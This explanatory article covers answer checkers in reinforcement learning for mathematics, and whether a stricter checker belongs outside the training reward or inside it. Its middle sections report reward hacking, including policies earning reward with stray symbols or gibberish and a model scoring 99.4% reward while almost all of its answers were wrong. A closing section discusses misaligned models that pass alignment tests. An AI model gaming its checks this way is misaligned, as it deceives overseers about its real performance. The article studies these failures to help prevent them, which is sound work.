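# Stricter answer checkers in mathematics reinforcement learning: hold them out or train on them

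## Answer checkers in mathematics training and the ways to use a second one

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose results a program can check. In mathematics, the model works through a problem, states a final answer, and earns a reward if that answer matches a stored reference answer. An *answer checker*, which many papers call a verifier, decides whether the two match. It is usually a short program and sometimes another language model. The best-known model trained this way is R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* reports that R1 tried different approaches to mathematics and code problems during training and received a reward of 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise.

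Checkers make mistakes, and training reinforces whatever the checker accepts. Suppose a developer also has a *stricter checker*, which accepts fewer wrong answers than the *training checker* that supplies the reward but may also reject more correct ones. The developer can keep it out of the reward as a *held-out checker* and use it to detect when the model starts to exploit the training checker's mistakes. Or the developer can *fold it in* by using it in the reward, alone or with the training checker. That closes the known loopholes, but the model then optimizes against the stricter checker too.

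### The training loop

The model under training is the *policy*. For each problem it samples a group of $G$ responses, often eight or more. The checker gives each response $i$ a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0, and the training algorithm then compares each response with its own group. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, write as

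$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s + \epsilon}$$

Here $A_i$ is the *advantage* of response $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group, $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes the response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that every token of a response gets the same advantage. An answer that is correct by luck after ten lines of bad algebra therefore reinforces all ten lines.

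If a problem's reference answer is 12345 and four responses end in 12345, 12346, 12435 and 617, a checker that requires exact equality gives rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct response has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. A checker that accepts a relative difference of one part in ten thousand allows a margin of about 1.2 here, so 12346 also passes. The rewards become 1, 1, 0, 0 and the advantages +1, +1, −1, −1. The wrong answer 12346 is now reinforced as much as the correct one instead of being mildly penalized, and the correct one is reinforced less than before.

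If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. If $k$ of the $G$ responses pass, each passing response has an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$, which is largest when only one passes. The textbook attributes this to a bias of GRPO, in which questions that nearly all responses get right, or nearly all get wrong, have a small standard deviation and therefore large advantages. For checker errors, this bias matters most on hard problems. When seven of eight attempts fail and the eighth passes by mistake, that wrong response gets an advantage of +2.65. Among the variants of GRPO, Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation, and DAPO discards groups in which all rewards are equal. But Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers.

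### From response to verdict

A rule-based checker extracts the answer, cleans it up, and compares it with the reference answer. ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils*, from the reinforcement-learning framework Trinity, is a typical example. The program first looks for the policy's last boxed expression, since training prompts usually require a boxed answer. If there is no box, it looks for a phrase such as "the answer is", and failing that, it takes the last number in the response. It then strips units, dollar signs and typesetting commands. If both answers are numbers, it accepts them when they agree to a relative tolerance of $10^{-4}$. Otherwise it compares intervals and matrices part by part, and uses a computer algebra system for the remaining expressions.

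The same code accepts 12346 when the reference is 12345. It also accepts 1234500 and 123.45, because it allows for percentages by trying the reference multiplied and divided by 100. Its documentation nonetheless describes the function as a strict comparison, and AgentScope's *trinity.common.rewards.qwen25_eval module* lists a checker with that description among the framework's reward functions. In AReaL, a training system from inclusionAI, a comment beside the same tolerance warns that it significantly affects results for one dataset. The code just below the comment contains a stricter rule for whole-number references that would reject 12346, but the rule is switched off.

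A tolerance keeps a policy from losing its reward for rounding differently from the answer key, but some real mistakes are smaller than the tolerance. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical physics calculations, set tolerances of 0.5% to 2% according to how much rounding moved the answers, then computed the wrong answers that 97 named errors would produce, each over 500 sets of inputs. Whether final-answer grading caught an error depended on the error's size relative to the tolerance. In the hardest version of one task, the calibration of a radiotherapy beam, grading never caught the omission of either of two correction factors that the protocol requires.

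### False positives and false negatives

A *false positive* is a wrong response that the checker accepts, and a *false negative* is a correct response that it rejects. *Precision* is the share of accepted responses that are correct, and *recall* is the share of correct responses that the checker accepts. For example, if 600 of 1,000 responses are correct, and the checker accepts 540 of those and 4 of the 400 wrong ones, its precision is 540/544, or 99.3%, and its recall is 540/600, or 90%.

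Precision depends on the policy as well as the checker. If only 50 of 1,000 responses are correct, the same checker, with the same error rates, accepts 45 correct responses and nine or ten wrong ones, so precision drops to about 83%. The false-positive rate (the share of wrong responses that pass, here 1%) and the false-negative rate (the share of correct responses that fail, here 10%) are therefore often better measures.

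Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, made the most detailed measurement of rule-based mathematics checkers on fixed samples. They drew 1,000 problems from each of four training datasets, collected two responses to each from models of different strength, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer agreed with the reference. Two human annotators judged 1,000 examples and agreed closely with GPT-4o. On responses from the strongest model in the study, the three checkers had precision of about 99% or better on every dataset, but their recall was much lower. On Skywork-OR1, the hardest dataset, recall was 88% and 86% for the two checkers that parse mathematical notation, and 78% for the one that mostly compares strings. The correct answers rejected included 45° where the reference was $\pi/4$, and a binomial coefficient written out as a product.

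Recall also fell as the responding model got stronger. It averaged 0.92 for the two models that produce long chains of reasoning, well below the figure for weaker models. Huang and colleagues explain that only strong models solve the complex problems whose answers the rules handle badly. They compared different models rather than one policy at different stages of training, but their result suggests that a rule-based checker may withhold reward from a larger share of correct answers as the policy improves.

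How often a checker rejects correct answers depends largely on its configuration. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or a line break, so any rejection is a false negative and nobody has to judge the case. Four widely used checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, even though Xin scored each one only on the forms it is supposed to handle. Two of the four were settings of the same library, and they gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the pairs of reference answer and rewrite. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures under that library's default setting.

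Xin also tested for false positives by adding one to the reference answer. Three configurations rejected every such answer. The fourth, which uses the $10^{-4}$ tolerance, rejected all of them for references below 10,000 and accepted all of them for references of 10,000 or more. Its false-positive rate over all 1,287 references was therefore 16%, the share of references that were 10,000 or more.

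This is compatible with the near-perfect precision that Huang and colleagues found, even though one of the checkers they tested comes from the Qwen2.5-Math evaluation code, which is also the source of the Trinity checker with the $10^{-4}$ tolerance. An ordinary sample contains few answers that are wrong by exactly one on a reference above 10,000. Precision on a fixed sample measures how often the sampled models happened to make the mistakes that the checker misses. It doesn't bound how often a policy could make them once training rewards them, or show whether a policy would find such *exploitable* false positives.

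A wrong answer key is a separate problem from both kinds of checker error. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 16.4% of a model's answers that had been marked wrong were correct, because the reference was incomplete or the equivalence check had failed. Comparing two checkers that use the same key cannot reveal errors in that key. Neither checker will detect invalid reasoning behind a correct answer, either. Detecting that requires an *audit*, a trusted judgment of the response by a person or a much stronger system.

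### What "stricter" can mean

"Stricter" can mean that a checker accepts fewer wrong answers, or that it makes fewer errors in total, counting both wrong answers accepted and correct answers rejected. A checker often has one of these properties without the other. One measure of overall accuracy, which Gupta and Joshi call $J$, is 1 minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate. If errors are random, they multiply the training signal by $J$.

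Huang and colleagues report results for two checkers, one of which is more accurate but less strict than the other. On Skywork-OR1, the rule-based checker from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had precision of 0.988 and recall of 0.877. General-verifier, a small language model fine-tuned by its developers to compare answers, had precision of 0.980 and recall of 0.958. General-verifier misses far fewer correct answers, but for every 100 correct responses in the sample it accepts about 2.0 wrong ones, against 1.1 for the rule-based checker. Gupta and Joshi report the opposite case, a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses in one test but rejected 39.2% of the correct ones.

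A checker can also be strict about format. In the reward code of XTuner, a training toolkit, "strict" means that the answer must follow a particular marker, and "flexible" means that the last number in the text is accepted as the answer. Xin's audit shows that strictness about format has little to do with catching wrong values. The configuration that rejected the most harmless rewrites caught every off-by-one answer, but so did the one that accepted 95.2% of the harmless rewrites. From here on, a stricter checker is one that accepts fewer wrong answers. Overall accuracy is named explicitly where it is meant.

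### Five uses of a second checker

A developer with two checkers can leave the stricter one out of the reward, use it in place of the training checker, or combine the two. A *gate* gives the reward only if both checkers accept the response. A *fallback* runs the second checker only when the first rejects, so the response earns the reward if either accepts. An average gives half the reward when they disagree. The table shows the reward for each of the four possible pairs of verdicts, with the tolerance-based program as the training checker and the exact comparison as the stricter one.

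| Training checker | Stricter checker | Example (reference 12345) | Held out | Replacement | Gate | Fallback | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| accepts | accepts | 12345 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| accepts | rejects | 12346 | 1, and the checker gap widens | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| rejects | accepts | a correct answer in a form that only the stricter checker can read | 0, and the checker gap narrows | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
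| rejects | rejects | 617 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The *checker gap* is the training checker's acceptance rate minus the held-out checker's on the same responses. In the group of four above, it is 2/4 minus 1/4, or 0.25. Both checkers are imperfect, so correct answers that one accepts and the other rejects also affect the gap.

Some of these options are equivalent if both checkers extract the answer in the same way and differ only in tolerance. The exact checker then accepts nothing that the other rejects, so the third row of the table never occurs. A gate is the same as a replacement, and a fallback is the same as the training checker alone. The choice matters when the checkers fail on different responses, as a rule-based program and a language model do.

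However strict the second checker is, using it as a gate can only tighten the reward, and using it as a fallback can only loosen it. A fallback keeps every false positive of the training checker and adds any that the second checker makes. Huang and colleagues used a fallback in their training runs. On Skywork-OR1, they report that the Hugging Face rules alone had precision of 0.988 and recall of 0.877. With a small language model as fallback, recall rose to 0.903 and precision fell to 0.954. For every 100 correct responses, this means that 2.6 more correct ones were accepted, while wrong acceptances rose from about 1.1 to 4.4. The language model alone had precision of 0.948 and recall of 0.721 on the same data. These figures suggest that a gate would have cut wrong acceptances to about 0.7 but accepted only about 70 of the 100 correct responses.

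Averaging the two checkers' scores halves the reward for a disputed answer, but this protects little on problems where the policy finds no correct answer, because rewards are compared within the group. In the group of four, the answer 12346 would earn half a point and still have an advantage of +0.30. If no response in the group were right, that half point would be the only reward, and after division by the standard deviation 12346 would have an advantage of +1.73, exactly what it would get for a full point.

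### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once someone optimizes it. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, formalize it for answer checkers. They assume a checker that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones, so the expected reward is the probability of a correct response plus the probability of an accepted error. Because only the total matters, reward can rise while correctness falls, which is *reward hacking*. They also prove that a complete record of training (every prompt, response, verdict and gradient) looks the same whether or not the accepted responses include errors, so no monitor that reads only this record can detect them. A held-out stricter checker provides evidence from outside the record. If the developer adds it to the reward, its verdicts become part of the record, and the proof applies again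 to any errors the new reward accepts. Holding the stricter checker out therefore lets the policy keep earning reward for mistakes the developer already knows how to catch. If the developer trains on it instead, training favours wrong answers that pass both checkers, and the developer needs another instrument to detect them.

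## What published training runs do with a second checker

Published accounts of mathematics training often describe a single checker. Developers who add a second usually put it into the reward as a fallback to recover correct answers that the rules reject, which loosens the reward. Few accounts mention a checker that scores training responses without affecting the reward. Huang and colleagues used second checkers in both roles in the same experiments, so their training runs are the most useful to examine closely.

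### A fallback in the reward and GPT-4o outside it

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model from Alibaba, with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a public collection of mathematics problems. Each batch held 1,024 problems with eight responses to each. In the baseline run, the reward came from Math-Verify, Hugging Face's rule-based checker. In the main comparison, they added a fallback checker, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small general reasoning model not trained specifically to check answers.

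The average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 41.0 before training, 55.0 after training with the rules alone, and 57.3 with the fallback. The fallback added 25.7% to the training time, but the rules-only run still scored lower when given more compute. The gain was 5.1 points on the 2024 AIME, a set of 30 competition problems, but only 0.3 points on OlympiadBench. These scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so they don't show how each run ended.

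On DeepScaleR responses, as on the Skywork-OR1 sample, the fallback accepted more wrong answers as well as more correct ones. Wrong acceptances rose from about 0.5 to 1.4 for every 100 correct responses. The extra correct acceptances could stop outweighing the extra wrong ones if the policy learns to produce more of the wrong answers that pass.

Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o as a held-out checker. At each checkpoint, they had the current policy answer a sample of 1,000 training problems and compared the training reward with GPT-4o's score, which they call the oracle reward. The two scores stayed close throughout training with the rules alone and with the untrained fallback. Several captions describe the oracle reward as judged by "combining with GPT-4o". If that means GPT-4o judged only the answers that the rules had rejected, the comparison could expose the fallback's false positives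 but not Math-Verify's.

They then fine-tuned the small fallback model to try to improve it. They took 1,000 other DeepScaleR problems, collected eight responses to each from a 32-billion-parameter model, and had GPT-4o label them. The fallback model judged the same responses, and they trained it on about 20,000 of its own written judgments that agreed with GPT-4o. On responses that the rules had rejected, its average recall rose from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73.

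The checker did worse when it was part of the reward. At about iteration 450, the training reward jumped but GPT-4o's score did not. GPT-4o's score then fell steeply, and benchmark accuracy collapsed. The best checkpoint reached 55.6, barely above the rules-only run. On the Skywork-OR1 problems, the training reward and GPT-4o's score diverged at about step 400, and the best checkpoint scored 55.5, compared with 58.7 for the rules alone. On a set of general science questions, they diverged after about 200 steps, and the gap grew to roughly 0.2. The policy from that run scored 35.9 on GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, compared with 36.4 for the untrained model.

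In most of the exploits, the policy's whole answer was a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or a long string of gibberish. In one example, the reference answer was 0.3, and the second checker interpreted the policy's stray symbol as the set {0.3}, then accepted it as equivalent to 0.3. The second checker was a fallback that ran only on answers Math-Verify had rejected, so it introduced the loophole. A gate requiring both checkers to accept an answer would have given these answers no reward.

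The fall in benchmark accuracy was also a warning, but it could have had many causes, while GPT-4o's disagreement with the checker on training problems pointed to the checker. It is less clear how well GPT-4o would detect subtler exploits, because almost any competent reader can tell that gibberish is not an answer. GPT-4o was also not fully independent of the checker, because it had labelled the checker's training data. If the checker had learned one of GPT-4o's mistakes, both would have accepted the same wrong answers and the disagreement would have stayed small.

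Fine-tuning a checker does not always have this result. A fallback built on general-verifier, another fine-tuned checker, reached 57.0 on DeepScaleR and 60.6 on Skywork-OR1 at its best checkpoints. Huang and colleagues also ran a fallback with xVerify-3B, a *discriminative* checker, which gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning. At the seven checkpoints they list, from step 50 to step 550, the training reward exceeded GPT-4o's score by 0.001 to 0.0036, with no upward trend. That is a net excess of fewer than four accepted responses in a thousand, although false positives and false negatives can partly cancel in this figure. The AIME score rose from 6.9 to 21.7 but fell from 18.6 to 16.2 along the way, so its final lead of 1.3 points over the untrained fallback means little, and the stable reward gap is more informative.

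### Other second checkers in the reward

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model, also called TinyV, as a fallback for PRIME, a rule-based checker that several training frameworks use. TinyV judges the answers that PRIME rejects. Before training it, the researchers examined 226,000 responses that PRIME had rejected on problems from the Big-Math collection. Two larger language models agreed that 87,000 of them, or 38.5%, were correct, and a manual review of 200 of those found one mistake. PRIME most often rejected correct answers because the answer or the reference contained ordinary language.

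With TinyV as the fallback, the average over four benchmarks rose from 51.8 to 54.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.2 to 60.0 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training took 6% longer. Much of the gain came from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems with hard-to-check answers that Xu and colleagues assembled, where scores rose by 10.0 and 6.4 points. Gains on the other three benchmarks averaged 0.2 and 1.6 points. The choice of training problems also favoured the fallback, since all 5,000 came from cases in which PRIME had rejected correct answers.

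Scores on the three standard benchmarks may understate what TinyV contributed, because PRIME graded them, while a language model graded HardVerify-Math. Training with TinyV can reward correct answers in forms that PRIME rejects, and a policy that uses those forms on the benchmarks loses credit.

In runs that used PRIME alone, Xu and colleagues also had the two larger models recheck the responses that PRIME rejected, without using the results in the reward. About 20% of responses were false negatives. Early in training, PRIME found no correct response for 50% of the problems, so the policy learned nothing from them. According to the larger models, only 35% of the problems had no correct response. But the larger models did not check the responses that PRIME accepted, so this monitoring could not have shown the policy exploiting PRIME. Gupta and Joshi point out that the study also gives no false-positive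 rate for TinyV itself.

A model-based checker can also replace the rules altogether. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a family of discriminative checkers on labelled responses from 15 language models and used the 7-billion-parameter version as the only reward. On the mathematics part of their test set, this version judged 96.4% of answers correctly, against 86.7% for Math-Verify. The difference between the models trained with the two checkers was much smaller. Averaged over seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B scored 73.0 with xVerify as the reward and 72.2 with Math-Verify, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 61.2 and 60.4. On MATH-500, the only one of the seven devoted to mathematics, the differences were 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.1 for Llama. Chen and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and attribute the modest gain partly to the limited capacity of the two models.

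These scores are unusually trustworthy in one respect. People graded all the final test responses, so neither training checker could inflate the scores by accepting wrong answers. Chen and colleagues also observed that the policy trained with Math-Verify learned to put a box at the end of every response, which they describe as reward hacking. But a boxed answer is no more likely to be wrong, so the habit looks more like a way of avoiding false negatives than a case in which reward rises while performance stalls.

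Differences in the training problems probably explain part of the variation in these gains. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on DeepScaleR and on its own Principia Collection, using three rewards: Math-Verify, general-verifier, and GPT-OSS-120B, a large open-weight model from OpenAI. The strong model-based checker mattered most on the data that was harder to verify. The paper also tested the checkers on 168 answers about which Math-Verify and a judge based on OpenAI's o3 had disagreed, and GPT-OSS-120B reached 95.2% agreement. These answers were deliberately chosen as difficult cases for Math-Verify, so the test can't show how Math-Verify and GPT-OSS-120B compare on ordinary answers.

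### What developers report about their own models

Technical reports on released models give less detail than these experiments. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for answer checkers, states that most existing systems use rules to match the final answer against a reference. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the Allen Institute for AI's open models, describes such a reward. The checker normalizes the answer, compares it with the reference in the computer algebra system SymPy, and returns 1 or 0.

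The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares five rule-based checkers for training Skywork-OR1, an open reasoning model, using both human judgments and the checkers' own verdicts. One checker lost parts of an answer while parsing it, another occasionally stalled, and two had higher rates of both false positives and false negatives. The final reward parses the answer with Math-Verify and accepts it if the resulting text matches the reference exactly. Otherwise it falls back on the same library's equivalence test.

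The Skywork developers used additional checkers to choose a reward before any policy could optimize against it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends a more systematic version of this step, in which developers *fuzz* a checker before training by feeding it many generated inputs in search of errors. They also compare permissive and stricter variants and inspect the cases where they disagree. Developers can then fix a known loophole without yet deciding whether to keep the stricter variant out of the reward. However, the comparison covers only the inputs that the developers generate, and a policy may later produce others.

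*MiroMind-M1* (2025), which describes another open mathematics model, modifies Math-Verify to make it more accurate and uses the new version in the reward. The paper argues that a checker that penalizes correct answers can push a policy towards needlessly complicated reasoning. It reports that training benefits from the more accurate checker, and that its 32-billion-parameter model gives shorter correct responses than an early version of Skywork-OR1. That comparison is weak evidence about checkers, since the two models differ in other ways too.

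ByteDance came closest to facing the choice between holding out a stricter checker and training on it. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) describes two language models that compare a response with the reference answer. Seed-Verifier follows principles written by people and answers yes or no. Seed-Thinking-Verifier reasons at length first, and ByteDance trained it by reinforcement learning alongside other mathematical tasks. The developers say the newer checker makes reward hacking more difficult, gives consistent verdicts on equivalent forms such as $2^{19}$ and 524288, and handles unusual cases better. They consider its precision worth the large amount of computation, and they present it as a source of reward, not as a monitor for the older checker.

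On 456 human-labelled examples, Seed-Verifier was right 82.7% of the time and Seed-Thinking-Verifier 99.3%. The developers chose these examples from cases that Seed-Verifier could not handle stably, so the difference on ordinary responses must be much smaller. During training, both checkers were more than 98% accurate. These figures support the claims about consistency and unusual cases better than the claim about reward hacking, which would need a test against a policy trained to earn reward. The checker that failed in Huang and colleagues' experiments also reasoned before giving its verdict, though it was a small model with much less training.

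*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) concerns written proofs, for which matching a final answer is not enough. DeepSeek trained a language model to find faults in proofs and used it to improve the model that writes them. A second check, which DeepSeek calls meta-verification, tests whether the faults the checker reports are real, and this keeps the checker accurate as the proof-writing model improves. DeepSeek alternated between improving the two models and used extra computation to label proofs that were hard to judge.

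The table sets these accounts beside the experiments described above.

| Model or experiment | Training checker | Second checker | Role of the second checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3* | Rules with a SymPy comparison | None in the description of the reward | None |
| *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* | Exact match, then Math-Verify's equivalence test | Four other rule-based checkers | Comparison before training |
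| *MiroMind-M1* | Improved version of Math-Verify | None in the description of the reward | None |
| *Seed1.5-Thinking* | Seed-Verifier | Seed-Thinking-Verifier | Improved source of reward |
| *DeepSeekMath-V2* | Trained proof checker | Meta-verification | Quality control of the proof checker |
| *Reasoning over mathematical objects* | Math-Verify, general-verifier or GPT-OSS-120B | None within a run | Alternative rewards in separate runs |
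| Chen and colleagues | xVerify-7B or Math-Verify | Human graders | Audit of the final test responses |
| Xu and colleagues | PRIME | TinyV; two larger language models | Fallback; held out, but only for rejected responses |
| Huang and colleagues | Math-Verify | Models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters; GPT-4o | Fallback; held out at each checkpoint |

None of the five accounts of released models describes a held-out answer checker that scored training responses throughout a run. Developers may still have used one, since they have little reason to list every internal measurement in a technical report. The published record is therefore more informative about how these teams built their rewards than about how they watched for exploitation, and it contains no gate. The experiments with fallbacks and replacements mainly measure the benefit of recovering false negatives, so their gains don't show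 how much a stricter reward would help.

### When the reward and the metric are the same function

A developer without a held-out checker can still look at benchmark scores, but many open training pipelines use one function as the reward, the benchmark metric and the answer extractor. According to Huang and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen team wrote its mathematics checker for evaluation, and another project later adopted it as a reward. *CompassVerifier* (2025) presents a single checker for both evaluation and reward. Sharing a function saves work and keeps training and test scores on the same scale, but the test then makes the same grading errors as the reward.

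Suppose a policy answers 60 of 100 test problems correctly and the shared function also accepts two wrong answers, so the reported accuracy is 62%. Training then teaches the policy a habit that gets eight wrong answers accepted, while it still answers only 60 correctly. The reported accuracy rises to 68%, and the training reward rises too. New test problems don't remove the error, because it lies in the function that grades them. If that function accepts 12346 for 12345 during training, it will also accept it on the test.

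The extractor can make a policy look better at mathematics even if it accepts no wrong answers. An untrained model may solve a problem but leave its answer unboxed, and a function that reads only boxes will mark the response wrong. If training teaches the model to use the box, its score rises even if it solves no additional problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the choice of extraction method alone can move scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points. That is several times the gain from any of the fallbacks on the standard benchmarks, so a comparison between two rewards is hard to interpret unless the same independent grader scores both policies.

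Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol that addresses this. Researchers should log an oracle reward beside the training reward and describe the evaluation grader separately from the training checker. They should measure the checker's false-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, and probe model-based checkers with adversarial inputs. They should also report the checker's version and extraction settings. Skywork's developers found that details of Math-Verify changed between versions, which supports this recommendation. Finally, researchers should report the last checkpoint as well as the best one. In the run with the fine-tuned fallback, the best checkpoint scored slightly above the rules-only run, but the run had collapsed by the end.

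Logging an oracle reward on a sample takes far fewer oracle calls than training on that reward. Huang and colleagues sent GPT-4o 1,000 problems per checkpoint, fewer than the 1,024 in a single training batch. With one response per problem, more than a third of samples that size will miss an exploit that occurs once in 1,000 responses. But an exploit that is spreading through the policy's responses will soon be common enough to appear.

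Cost also helps to explain which checkers stay outside the reward. Xu and colleagues found their two larger models too slow and expensive to run on every response, so they trained TinyV as a reward source instead. The larger models remained available for offline analysis. This division depends more on prices and hardware than on any principle about monitoring, and some developers already accept the higher cost. ByteDance did so for Seed-Thinking-Verifier, and the runs in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* used a 120-billion-parameter model as the reward.

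## The case for keeping the stricter checker out of the reward

Some checkers are too expensive to use in the reward, but a developer who can afford to train on one still has two reasons to hold it out. First, a held-out checker provides information about correctness that training alone cannot generate. Second, if the developer uses the held-out checker to decide which runs to keep, it retains accuracy that it may lose once a policy trains against it.

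### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues state the argument about information most precisely. For a problem $x$ and a response $y$, $R(x,y)$ is 1 if the training checker accepts the response and 0 if it rejects it, while $c(x,y)$ is 1 if the response is actually correct and 0 if it is not. Training uses $R$ and has no access to $c$. An *accepted error* is a response with $R=1$ and $c=0$. They assume the checker has no false negatives, so $c \le R$ and the acceptance rate is $p = p_G + p_H$, where $p_G$ is the probability of a correct response and $p_H$ the probability of an accepted error.

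Many versions of $c$ are consistent with the same verdicts. Suppose the reference answer is 12345 and the tolerance-based checker also accepts 12346. Both answers may be correct because the problem asks for an estimate, only 12345 may be correct, or the answer key may contain a misprint and only 12346 is correct. The checker returns the same verdicts in all three cases.

Suppose two training runs differ only in which version of $c$ is true, and both start from the same policy and use the same random choices. At the first step, they draw the same problem and sample the same response, the checker returns the same verdict, and the policy receives the same update. The second step therefore also starts from identical policies, and so on to the end of training. The two records contain the same prompts, responses, verdicts, probabilities and gradients, so any monitor that reads only the record must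 give the same result for both runs.

Moya and colleagues derive three limits from this:

- **Detection (Proposition 4.1).** If every accepted response is correct in one run and some are wrong in the other, a monitor raises its alarm equally often in both. Its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.
- **Identification (Proposition 4.2).** Knowing that errors exist doesn't help to find them. For any $c_1$ under which the policy produces both correct responses and accepted errors, $c_2 = R - c_1$ swaps the two groups and fits the verdicts equally well. A monitor's label for an accepted response is right under one and wrong under the other, so under at least one of them it errs with probability ½ or more.
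- **Selective control (Proposition 4.3).** No method that uses only the record can guarantee to lower $p_H$ without also lowering $p_G$. An update that makes 12346 rarer removes errors if 12345 is the right answer, and removes correct answers if the key has a misprint.

The limit on control applies to some standard safeguards. Many developers penalize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from a reference model's. If that divergence is $K$, the probability of an accepted error can differ from the reference model's by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. The penalty therefore limits how much the error rate can change, but it doesn't determine whether the rate rises or falls, and once $K$ reaches 2 the bound allows any change.

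In one experiment, Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to replace the digits of a sequence according to given rules, using a checker that tested only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After training with GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. This shows that a model can earn a nearly perfect reward while getting almost every answer wrong. It doesn't show how often such a failure would arise by itself, because the researchers had deliberately included copied hints in the model's earlier fine-tuning.

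The propositions rule out a guarantee that holds for every version of $c$ consistent with the verdicts. Dropping the assumption of no false negatives doesn't make such a guarantee possible, because it only adds versions of $c$ to those used in the proofs. A monitor can still succeed on a particular task if it uses knowledge from outside the record. For example, the single-symbol answers in Huang and colleagues' runs are easy to recognize as wrong.

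A held-out checker helps to the extent that the developer has reason to trust its verdicts. If it never rejects a correct response, every response that the training checker accepts and the held-out checker rejects is an accepted error, and the share of such responses is a lower bound on $p_H$. If it sometimes rejects correct responses, the developer needs to estimate how often. An audit directly reveals $c$ for one response, and Moya and colleagues also use audits to correct the training. If the stricter checker becomes a gate, the developer loses the evidence from disagreements between the checkers, because no rewarded response can then fail the stricter one, however many errors remain.

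### Discarding runs instead of training against the test

The other argument comes from research on AI misalignment, which studies models whose goals differ from those their developers intended. Suppose a developer has many ideas for training an aligned model, but only 10% of them work. The developer has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The developer picks an idea at random, trains a model, and tests it after training. If the model fails, the developer discards it and tries another idea. Of every 100 models, 10 are aligned, of which 9 pass, and 90 are misaligned, of which 9 also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. Since 18 in 100 models pass, the developer needs between five and six runs on average to get a model that passes.

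The developer could instead train the model with a penalty for failing the test. The argument assumes that the test is easy to circumvent, meaning that for every misaligned model that fails, there is another with almost the same parameters that is also misaligned but passes. Gradient descent can then avoid the penalty with a small change that leaves the misalignment in place. Nearly every model passes, and the chance that a passing model is aligned is probably still about 10%. Unlike the 50% figure, which follows from Bayes' rule, the 10% figure is a judgment about how gradient descent will behave.

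Whether this reasoning applies to mathematics depends largely on the checker. If the checker requires an exact match with 12345, a policy that answers 12346 can pass only by giving the right number, although the reasoning behind it may still be bad. The argument applies much better when the checker is a language model. In Huang and colleagues' runs, the policies that exploited one had only to produce a stray symbol, which is a far smaller change than learning to solve the problem.

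The calculation also assumes that each new run's outcome is independent of the last. In mathematics training, a restarted run usually has the same base model, problems and checker, so the model may well learn to exploit the same loophole. But the outcome also depends on chance. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a language model judged answers to problems from the MATH benchmark, and 5 of 10 runs collapsed even though they differed only in their random seeds. If half of all runs collapsed and the test were as accurate as the one above, 90% of the runs that passed would be sound, and the developer would need two runs on average.

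A misalignment test of this kind produces one result for a finished model. A held-out answer checker scores thousands of responses during training, and developers can act on its scores by stopping early, choosing a checkpoint or repairing the reward. Each of those decisions selects for policies that score well on the checker, so the process can gradually overfit to it. This pressure is much weaker than that of a gradient computed from the checker's scores, but it differs from the pure resampling that gives the 50% figure.

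A published reply to the argument begins with the same rule, written as odds. If $A$ means that the model is aligned and $T$ that it passes the test, then

$$\frac{P(A \mid T)}{P(\text{not } A \mid T)} = \frac{P(T \mid A)}{P(T \mid \text{not } A)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)}$$

The first factor on the right measures how well the test separates good models from bad ones, and the second is the base rate. The choice of training method can change both. With the test held out, the example gives $9 \times \tfrac{1}{9} = 1$, or even odds. Training against the test may reduce the first factor to 1, which makes the test useless, but it may also produce more aligned models. If the base rate rises from 10% to 60%, the developer has a 60% chance of ending up with an aligned model instead of 50%, and doesn't have to discard any runs. According to the reply, near neighbours don't determine where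 training will end up, because the rest of the objective may push towards or away from them. The base rate matters most for a developer who can afford only one run and so cannot resample.

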